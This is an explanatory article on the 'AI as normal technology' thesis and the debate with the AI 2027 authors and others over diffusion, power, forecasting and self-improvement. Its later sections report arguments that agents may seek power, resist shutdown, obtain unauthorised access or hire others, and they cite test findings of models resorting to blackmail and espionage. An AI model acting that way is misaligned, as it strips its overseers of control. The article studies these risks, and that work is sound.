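# AI as normal technology, the view that advanced AI is a tool people can control

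## What "normal technology" means

AI as normal technology is the view that artificial intelligence, however capable it becomes, is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. On this view, AI will change a great deal over decades, and people can and should keep it under their control as a tool. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, set out the view in an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. Their 2024 book, *AI Snake Oil*, is about AI products that do not do what their sellers promise.

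Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the essay to counter a view they find among both optimists and pessimists, that AI is something close to a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps one day superintelligent. A superintelligence would far surpass humans in almost every cognitive task, a concept they consider incoherent as usually understood. By coincidence, one of the best-known statements of the rival view had come out two weeks earlier. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, in which AI systems take over AI research, improve themselves and become superintelligent within a few years. In the notes to a podcast episode, Rodriguez and Cox describe its ending as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The AI Futures Project later replied to the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which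 puts the start of such a self-improvement loop two to ten years away.

The statement "AI is normal technology" is a description, a prediction and a prescription. "AI as Normal Technology" describes present AI systems as tools and argues that picturing them as humanlike minds is neither accurate nor useful. For the foreseeable future, it predicts that economic and social transformation will take decades and that people and organisations will stay in control, with more and more of their work consisting of supervising AI. It presents this as the median outcome, not a certainty. It also recommends that people treat AI as a tool they can govern, which it says requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

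### From invention to diffusion

Most of the case for "decades" rests on a distinction between four stages. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. *Innovation* turns a method into a product, such as a program that offers doctors a second opinion on a diagnosis. *Adoption* happens when one doctor or hospital decides to use it. *Diffusion* is the wider social process by which use spreads, and for a disruptive technology it can require new ways of organising a firm as well as new norms and laws. For example, hospitals have to work out who checks the program's suggestions, and courts have to decide who is liable for a wrong one. A company can put the program online in a day, but adoption and diffusion depend on how fast people and institutions change. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 follow-up by Narayanan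 and Kapoor, cites an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors reported using AI, but about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI where errors can kill people or deprive them of liberty. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay "AI as Normal Technology" draws on an earlier list of about fifty applications that make decisions about individuals by predicting their future, such as criminal-risk and child-maltreatment scores. Most still used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. One reason is that it is hard to test a complex model for every condition it will meet. The software company Epic's sepsis-prediction tool did well in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of the signals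 in its training data was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is too late for a warning to be useful.

The outside world also limits how fast developers can improve a product. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allows more driving and more driving produces better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much bigger each round could be than the last. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process in each sector, and in each firm for harder tasks.

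Organisations also take time to change. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on Paul David's economic history of electrification. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electric dynamos had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified saw no great gain in efficiency until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained. They could learn how to do this only by experiment.

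How closely AI is following that pattern is still unclear, and Narayanan and Kapoor have only early evidence. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this use came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and that a chatbot costs far less to try than a computer did. In 2025 they added that almost a year after "thinking" models arrived in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Early use was therefore shallow, but these figures are little help in judging how fast it deepens, which a forecast of decades requires. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that new AI capabilities reach everybody at once, whereas price and access kept many people from using electricity for years. They think this has probably made diffusion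 slightly faster, and has made it feel much faster.

### A long causal chain

The stages matter more to Narayanan and Kapoor than any particular forecast. Their September 2025 guide reduces their thesis to the claim that a long causal chain runs from an increase in AI capability to an effect on society. Benefits and harms, they argue, arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, so individuals, firms and governments have many points at which to intervene. If that is right, the speed of capability research is a secondary worry. Narayanan and Kapoor extend the claim even to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, because many of the limits on a system's power lie outside the system and can't be removed by redesigning it.

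A weak model does not support the view that AI is normal technology, and a breakthrough would not count against it. Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor told the new supporters that they might have misunderstood the essay. They call their claim very weak, almost a tautology to anyone who shares it, so a reader might suspect that nothing could refute it.

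*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement with the AI 2027 team in the magazine Asterisk, defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. The AI 2027 team accepts that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, but expects it soon. Their median dates in November 2025 were 2030, 2033 and 2035. The two sides disagree largely about where strong AGI could come from. Kapoor and Narayanan think no one can build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from use in the world,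 which is slow. The AI 2027 team expects it to follow quickly once AI systems fully automate AI research.

### What the view leaves open

A technology can be normal in this sense without being mundane. The authors hold that nobody can predict the social effects of a powerful technology from the technology alone, and they cite chatbots as evidence. Most observers were surprised by the spread of AI companions and by the "AI psychosis" that flattering chatbots can contribute to, while the AI-driven election manipulation that many had predicted had not materialised by September 2025. The authors also accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. In the Asterisk statement, they agreed that within a few years AI systems would likely match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability.

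Narayanan and Kapoor decline to guess what comes after the world they describe. They write that at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about how to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. The AI 2027 team has pressed them for a picture of 2035 or 2045 and regards the refusal as a defect. The refusal is consistent with their rejection of technological determinism, the idea that a technology determines its own future. They think human choices could still lead to radically different worlds, including the one in AI 2027. This makes their prediction hard to separate from their advice, because if things go badly, a defender can always answer that people did not follow the advice. They also leave out military AI, which they say needs its own analysis because of its classified capabilities and unusual dynamics.

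### Resilience over non-proliferation

Slow diffusion does not stop criminals, who can misuse a new capability without waiting for any organisation to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, and for such risks they rely on resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They reject non-proliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download. They think such limits are infeasible to enforce, because the know-how is widespread and training costs keep falling, and risky, because a society that depends on a few companies' models has single points of failure. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their May 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, extends the argument to emergency measures. They define an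 intervention as extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal processes of government. The more of these features it has, the stronger they think the case for it must be. They would rather invest in AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, and in better screening of synthetic-biology orders, because these measures help whatever tools an attacker uses. They admit that this requires slow policymaking across many agencies, which the American federal government is bad at. They also admit that some resilience measures, such as releasing open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they advise caution there and a readiness to change course. The AI 2027 group takes the opposite approach in its sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe and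 in which the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions.

### The dispute over the word

Some readers find "normal" an absurd word for the future that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. In the long run, the two expect that AI could automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical ones after the Industrial Revolution. People who lost manual work to machines could move into cognitive work. If machines of nearly human ability do most of that too, the change hardly resembles the arrival of the internet, and it is fair to ask what work people would do next. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people would still have a lot to do, such as controlling AI systems and deciding how to use them. By "normal" they meant only that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, not that some technologies are normal and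 others abnormal. They grant that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they rejected it because it would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception. This concedes most of the objection to the label but doesn't weaken their causal claim, because a long chain of causes can still lead to a very strange future.

In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series on AI in education, Audrey Watters (2026) has nearly the opposite worry, that the word "normal" makes AI too easy to accept. She allows that the word was chosen to push back against people who attribute all agency to technology and none to humans. But she thinks that calling AI the latest in a long line of ordinary technologies also implies that progress can go only one way, when people do have a choice. She draws on the historian David Noble, whose *Forces of Production*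 examined how corporate and military interests shaped industrial automation in post-war America. Noble argued that scientists and engineers pose as servants of a disembodied progress, and that this pose shields their work from political scrutiny.

Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Watters takes "normal" to mean mundane, a reading they had rejected a year earlier, and they oppose technological determinism as firmly as she does. They also hold that if AI is normal technology, then inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power matter far more than the catastrophic risks. Her criticism about refusing AI is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the spread of AI generally good, and they write at length about how policy can remove obstacles to it. They say much less about whether a school, for example, should adopt AI at all.

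Their newest venture leans the same way. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced on 10 November the founding of STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, a non-profit research organisation. They state its outlook in four theses:

- Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology that could bring broad benefits.
- The speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will set the pace of transformation.
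- Existing institutions are an important source of stability and also need serious reform.
- Managing the risks takes a broad portfolio of defences. Alignment, the effort to make a model's behaviour match what its developers or users intend, is one part of it, and resilience, now the most neglected part, must become central.

Kapoor and colleagues, who founded the view, disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and with people who treat present institutions as fixed and expect technology to conform to them. In medicine, for example, the first group promises rapid cures for nearly all diseases, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether drug testing could go faster.

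Narayanan and Kapoor list the original 2025 essay as the basis of their next book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027. The first question on STABL's research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, which the essay barely discussed.

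## Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that many limits on an AI system lie outside it depends on a distinction between what the system can do and what it is in a position to do. They draw it in the second part of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they split the idea of intelligence in two. Capability is what a system can do when someone gives it a task. Power is the ability to modify one's environment, and for that a system needs access, resources and permission as well as capability. The argument has four steps:

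1. Intelligence has no single scale. Writers on superintelligence often place species along a line and put AI far beyond humans, but nobody has defined intelligence well enough to measure different species that way.
2. AI's effects on the world depend on power, so power is the thing to analyse.
3. Humans owe their power to their tools. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate. Beside pre-technological humans they would count as "superintelligent".
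4. AI is one of these tools. Better AI therefore adds to the power of the people who use it, and does not by itself give AI any.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI cannot, in any useful sense, be more intelligent than people working with AI. They allow exceptions where speed decides the outcome, such as chess, where a human paired with an engine can hardly do better than accept its moves. But they think few real tasks need such speed. When one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate only the fast part while people keep control of the whole.

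Capability is neither sufficient nor necessary for power. A chess engine plays better than any human but has no power, since it cannot even choose its next opponent. An official who signs building permits may have ordinary abilities but can decide whether a town gets a hospital. A mediocre AI model that a city allowed to approve permits would therefore have more power than the chess engine. Capability can still lead to power, because people tend to hand authority to whoever seems most capable. A chess engine's skill is too narrow to obtain anything outside chess, but a system that could also write software, negotiate and plan might gain access that nobody meant to give it. For this reason, the fourth step of the argument is the weakest. Humans became powerful through tools, but this does not show that a tool can never become powerful itself.

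People who fear superintelligence worry that AI will grow more capable, gain power as a result, and escape human control. They doubt that anyone can keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining dangerous power, so they work on alignment, to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power and want to stop one from leading to the other. They are sceptical of alignment. The blogger dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, describes their approach as moving the work of safety from the models to the institutions, incentives and rules around them. On the podcast Hard Fork, Narayanan said that power belongs to both the system and its environment, and "that environment is something that we control" (reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, 2025).

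The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has since drawn a similar distinction in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get many people to cooperate. He argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, as it is commonly defined, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it is skill with abstract ideas, he argues, then the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, and physicists do not run the world. He adds that developers make models smarter by training them on valuable tasks such as coding, which has no strong connection with power.

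Patel is less reassuring about groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build a global empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink humanity. People could lose a great deal of power this way without any system breaking its limits. One commenter on the essay goes further, arguing that one model could combine a physicist's understanding of nature with a politician's understanding of people, which rarely occur together in humans, and that thousands of near-identical copies of it could cooperate.

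Narayanan presented the distinction to a wider audience in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, the 9 October 2026 episode of The Ezra Klein Show. Klein framed the interview around whether AI is a kind of "alien mind" or is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies that people already have a road map for it.

### Super-sized machines

Scott Alexander, who wrote the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, thinks its vocabulary obscures the simple idea that one thing can be clearly more intelligent than another, even though neither intelligence nor size has a single scale. He borrows the comparison with size from *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues that uses the usual arguments against superintelligence to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human. It is unclear whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than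 a person, and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a human. Similarly, nobody can settle whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about both. Alexander thinks AI could surpass humans by that kind of margin.

The parody is effective against the claim that superintelligence is incoherent, because a quantity can be vague in the middle of its range and still be clear at the extremes. It is less effective against the claim that power is what matters. A jumbo jet is far larger than its pilot, but the pilot still decides where it flies. Whether a very capable AI would also stay under human control depends on whether it acts on goals of its own, which comparing sizes can't settle.

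Alexander also sees no reason to think that the limit of performance is the human level, or even that there is a single human level. The best person in a village loses to the best in a city, who loses to the best in the world. He suggests that an observer in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the limit of forecasting. By 2010, the limit would have seemed to be "superforecasters", the unusually accurate forecasters Philip Tetlock had identified. Humans evolved on the African savannah under no particular pressure to forecast as well as possible.

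In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that Alexander assumes the biological notion of human ability that they reject. They think trained teams with simple computational tools, though not unaided brains, can extract almost all the useful information in the available data. Better polling would lower the smallest achievable error, and advances in AI could improve human forecasters too.

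Counting tools as part of human ability refutes the savannah argument but not the historical one, since each of the earlier ceilings Alexander cites also applied to people using the tools of their day. It also makes it harder for AI to surpass humans, because if human ability includes the use of AI, then AI can beat humans only where a person adds nothing to the machine, as in chess. Alexander concedes that nobody knows where the limits of forecasting lie, and that they could be exactly where people are now.

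### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think that chance causes much of the error in both areas and that humans are already close to the minimum possible error. They admitted that the prediction needs care, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration or impatience.

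In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that the best models had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. The objection is sound, because old scores cannot show what trained people can do with today's tools, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer. The benchmark is also only partly about geopolitics. According to the research group Epoch AI, it takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases, which cover armed conflict but also economic statistics and share prices.

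Live contests test current AI systems, which avoids relying on old scores. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a tournament for forecasting a wide variety of events, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). While that contest was still running, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that five of the top ten entrants were AI agents. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close. The Cup ranks individual entrants, so an AI that wins it has not necessarily beaten a team of professionals.

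The closest test to the one Narayanan and Kapoor described is in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which compared a team of ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the humans won. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the professionals still outscored every individual bot that summer, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

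The prediction has survived so far, but only just. Bots have drawn level with a professional team but have not clearly passed it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a tie if humans are close to the limit, but a tie would also occur if bots were still improving and about to overtake humans. The next few seasons should show which explanation is right, because the bots' score would settle around zero in the first case and keep rising in the second. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, already holds that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. He lists conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chances of a stock-market crash, as a remaining challenge. Conditional forecasts matter more for power than ordinary ones do, because anyone choosing between two actions has to predict the result of each.

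None of these results concerns persuasion, the more important half of the prediction. A system that could talk officials into granting it access would turn capability directly into power. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that subjects in persuasion tests often have little or nothing to lose by being persuaded. In their example, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, some tests measured only whether people believed a claim after talking to a model, and in others the model tried to get them to give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so success there is weak evidence that a model could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

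### The bottleneck calculation

Even an AI that outperformed people at many tasks would have to wait for everything it could not speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to make this point about AI research. Suppose AI speeds up a share *f* of some work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest as it was. As a fraction of the original time, the work now takes:

remaining time = (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*

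If a process takes ten years and AI does 40% of it ten times as fast, the whole process takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time, or 6.4 years. If AI speeds up 95% of it by the same factor, the process takes 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145 of the original time, or 1.45 years.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Ten times as fast | A hundred times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.4 years | 6.04 years | 6 years |
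| 95% | 1.45 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |

These shares are illustrative. When *f* is small, a better model saves little time. Raising *f* from 40% to 50% at the tenfold speed would save 0.9 years, whereas making the faster part instantaneous would save only 0.4. This arithmetic underlies the normal-technology view of hospitals and courts, where testing, deliberation and reorganisation take up much of the time.

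The AI Futures Project replies that AI laboratories, governments and armies are the institutions that matter most in its scenario, and that they are unlike hospitals. It describes laboratories as lightly regulated and extremely skilled at using AI, with no particular obstacle to adopting their own latest models. For government, it cites a survey in which 51% of employees used AI daily or several times a week, and for the military, $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. The group therefore thinks that *f* in the formula is already high, or soon will be, in these institutions. The case is much stronger for laboratories than for the other two. An official can use a chatbot every day and still spend most of a project waiting for a legislature, and the size of a contract does not measure how much of an army's work AI can speed up.

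The critics' deeper objection is that *f* need not stay fixed, because capability might remove some of the limits. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months. Alexander infers that the cars took so long because of poor data efficiency, meaning they needed far more experience than a person does to learn the same thing. He sees no reason why future systems should still need so much. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that some knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, as in drug testing and economic policy, and that societies probably will not and should not let AI developers expand such experiments quickly.

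Both are right about their own examples. A system that learns from less data needs fewer miles on the road, so part of that limit came from the system itself. But a patient's body takes time to respond to a drug, however clever the drug's designer was. For legal limits, Alexander suggests that laboratories with a superintelligence could use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. That would require the skill in persuasion that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI not to have.

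### Recursive self-improvement

The argument over *f* matters most inside AI laboratories, where AI speeds up the work of making better AI. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expected this work to be automated gradually, with no single moment at which AI begins to improve itself. They also doubted that more research would mean faster progress, because AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and neglected neural networks for decades. Alexander agrees that the change would be gradual but does not find this reassuring, comparing it to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but which nobody would want to ski down.

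Over the following year and a half Narayanan and Kapoor paid increasing attention to recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they wrote that it was not a crux for them, given the limits outside the system, and that the field was nowhere close to it anyway. A footnote conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved it. By July 2026 this condition was part of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November Kapoor and colleagues wrote that their new organisation would measure progress towards recursive self-improvement because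 their model of AI progress differs from the one behind most forecasts of it, and because they want early warning of AI's potential effects.

The phrase "unless and until" is a concession that external limits might not hold if AI became good enough at improving itself. If they were certain to hold, nothing that happened in a laboratory could undermine the framework, and there would be less need for an alarm.

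Their own evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing credits for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results as conference reviewers would and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

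The agents completed all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those of the human authors, but they dismissed those ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with time to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent. Their own AI reviews never recommended acceptance across dozens of rounds of revision, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

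Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their known position could have influenced the work, and say that they recruited collaborators who do not all share it. Some of those collaborators disagree about whether the agents failed because they lacked creativity or because they settled on conclusions early and could not use criticism.

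Agents do much better on research tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which agents beat human experts at optimising language models of about GPT-2's level, using weaker models to train stronger ones, and improving the software that runs automated experiments. A program can grade every attempt at these tasks, so an agent can try many changes and keep those that raise the score.

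How soon AI could improve itself therefore depends partly on how much of AI research takes this form. Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to speed up such narrow work, but they don't think this will lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress. They also admit that self-improvement may not require open-ended research. If laboratories can make most of the progress towards it by raising scores, the two rejected papers are weak evidence about how soon it will happen.

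Agents that learned to do open-ended research might still face other bottlenecks, and AI as Normal Technology names computing power and data from real-world experiments as possible ones. The limit on computing power may ease first. Companies already use agents to make AI systems more efficient, a task with a clear score, so more capable agents could ease that limit without new data centres. Real-world experiments would still take just as long. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that better AI should bring dramatic returns if the remaining bottlenecks prove easy to remove, and they plan to repeat their study regularly with newer models.

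Even people who take an intelligence explosion seriously disagree about how likely one is in the near term. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that one will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%. They agreed that the difference is not huge and that either figure is high enough to call for a plan.

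## Tools and agents

Calling AI a tool can be a claim about how its users should picture it, how it works, or who determines its effects on society. Whether a tool can become powerful in its own right depends partly on which of these claims is meant.

How users picture AI matters least to the view that it is a tool people can control. A programmer may get better work from a coding system by briefing it like a new colleague, and a student may learn more by treating a chatbot as a tutor. In a footnote to their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor set aside how users picture AI as a separate question.

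In engineering, calling a system a tool is a claim about how it works. A route planner is a tool in this sense because it computes an answer and a person does the driving. An agent also acts. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for a system, powered by a language model, that can plan and take actions towards a goal over many steps. Many AI products sold in 2026 were agents by that definition.

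Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is that people and institutions determine AI's effects. Western University's *We the Doomers* finds the same ambiguity about agency among people who fear AI. Some worry about the agency of the machine, which senses, plans and acts, while others worry that the public may be losing the agency of its social institutions.

An AI system can be an agent in the engineering sense and still be a tool in the social sense, meaning that people control it and are responsible for what it does. For example, a shop's AI agent might handle a refund over several days by reading the customer's emails, checking the warehouse database, querying the courier and issuing the payment, without anyone approving a step. But the shop chose to use the agent, capped each refund at £50, can switch it off, and has to answer for its mistakes. Conversely, people can in effect give up control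 to a system that takes no actions, as when a bank's staff approve whatever a credit-scoring formula recommends. To refute Narayanan and Kapoor, critics therefore have to show not only that AI systems now plan and act, but that this weakens human control.

### The argument from agency

The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. Agents are more useful than passive tools, so companies will build them.
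2. An agent with a long-range goal has reason to gain resources and to avoid being stopped.
3. A capable agent can obtain access that nobody granted it.
4. Its users therefore do not fix how much power it has.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools. Agents have an economic advantage because they do not wait for a person to approve and carry out each step. Branwen argues that they will also be more intelligent, because the methods that teach a system to choose actions can also teach it which data to study, how long to work on a problem, and when to consult a database. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, so engineers cannot get a docile tool just by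 wanting one.

Branwen's economic prediction has come true. The prediction about intelligence is less certain, because today's agents get much of their ability from models that developers first trained to predict text, which involves no action.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies will build agents. They also accept much of Branwen's reasoning, since they think that if a person has to approve every action, the approval becomes a rubber stamp or the product loses to a less safe one. However, while they call automating whole tasks from end to end "an ever-present temptation", they expect the resulting loss of control to act as a natural check, because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber,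 whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a car crash is easy to see and easy to blame on somebody. They contrast cars with social media, where it is very hard to trace a harm to a product and where market forces arguably failed. An agent that exceeds its permissions on someone else's server is closer to the social media case, at least until somebody finds out.

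### Power as a means to other ends

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the second premise in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal. He also argued that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. These include staying in existence, keeping one's final goal unchanged, improving one's abilities and technology, and acquiring resources. Under this argument, known as instrumental convergence, an agent whose goal is to keep a website running has a reason to prevent its own shutdown even if it has no survival instinct, because the website might fail if the agent is shut down.

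In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith turned this into a longer argument about systems that have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. Such a system might break into computers, obtain money or manipulate people. Carlsmith gave each of six steps a probability, assuming the earlier steps held, and multiplied them to reach about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. The two steps he originally considered least likely, at 40% each, were that systems that do not seek power in unintended ways would be much harder to build than superficially attractive ones that do, and that this power-seeking would grow until it disempowered humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the same two steps far more strongly than he did.

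Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the "paperclip maximiser" scenario, in which an AI seizes the world's resources because someone asked it for paperclips. They think organisations would catch such a system early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with more important work. They concede that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, is notorious for going wrong when it optimises a single objective over a long period. In a boat-racing game, an agent trained by reward circled one area to hit the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race. They expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open world.

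The reply to Bostrom in "AI as Normal Technology" works best against a system that takes instructions too literally to understand them. But Bostrom's argument does not require the system to misunderstand. An agent rewarded in training only for results may understand what its owner wants and still use a method the owner would have forbidden. It may also pass every early test because none of them included an obstacle worth evading.

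Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements ruled out an impact. The chance of a nuclear war, by contrast, depends on events that nobody can measure in advance. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a May 2026 reply to their essay, likens AI risk to nuclear war because the outcome depends on billions of deployment choices, on adversaries and on the emergent behaviour of complex systems. Each comparison fits part of the problem, because experiments can show whether a training method produces agents that seek power but not how many companies will use that method anyway.

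The same reply raises a sharper objection to the idea that users determine how much power an AI has. Narayanan and Kapoor trace human power to the use of tools, and AI systems can now use tools too. The May 2026 essay argues that people will give these systems goals by default, and that the systems can hire both people and other AIs. The normal-technology answer is that people delegate all of this autonomy. To hire anyone, an agent needs money and an account to hold it, and some person or institution decides whether it gets them. That is a good answer as long as agents have only the access that people give them, so it depends on the third premise.

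### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, agrees that power-seeking AI is a danger but doesn't think capable AI has to be an agent. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would represent their uncertainty. The system would have no goals that it could advance by changing the world. It could help human researchers and serve as a guardrail for agents, estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

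The proposal would make AI a tool by design, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on institutions to keep it one. Branwen's economic argument is an obstacle, because customers who want a job done will usually prefer a product that does it. Using Scientist AI as a guardrail partly avoids this problem, since companies could still sell agents. But Scientist AI would need institutions as well. Anyone with unrestricted access to a good enough predictor could turn it into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve some aim and then takes that action.

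### Too little initiative

When an agent does something its owner did not want, there are at least three possible explanations: it malfunctioned and did its task badly, it pursued the task past the limits on it (over-persistence), or it had an aim of its own. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for a model that pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model. Its earlier research found harmful actions in test scenarios that involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Over-persistence is enough for the argument from agency, because Bostrom's reasoning applies to any goal, including one that a person assigned.

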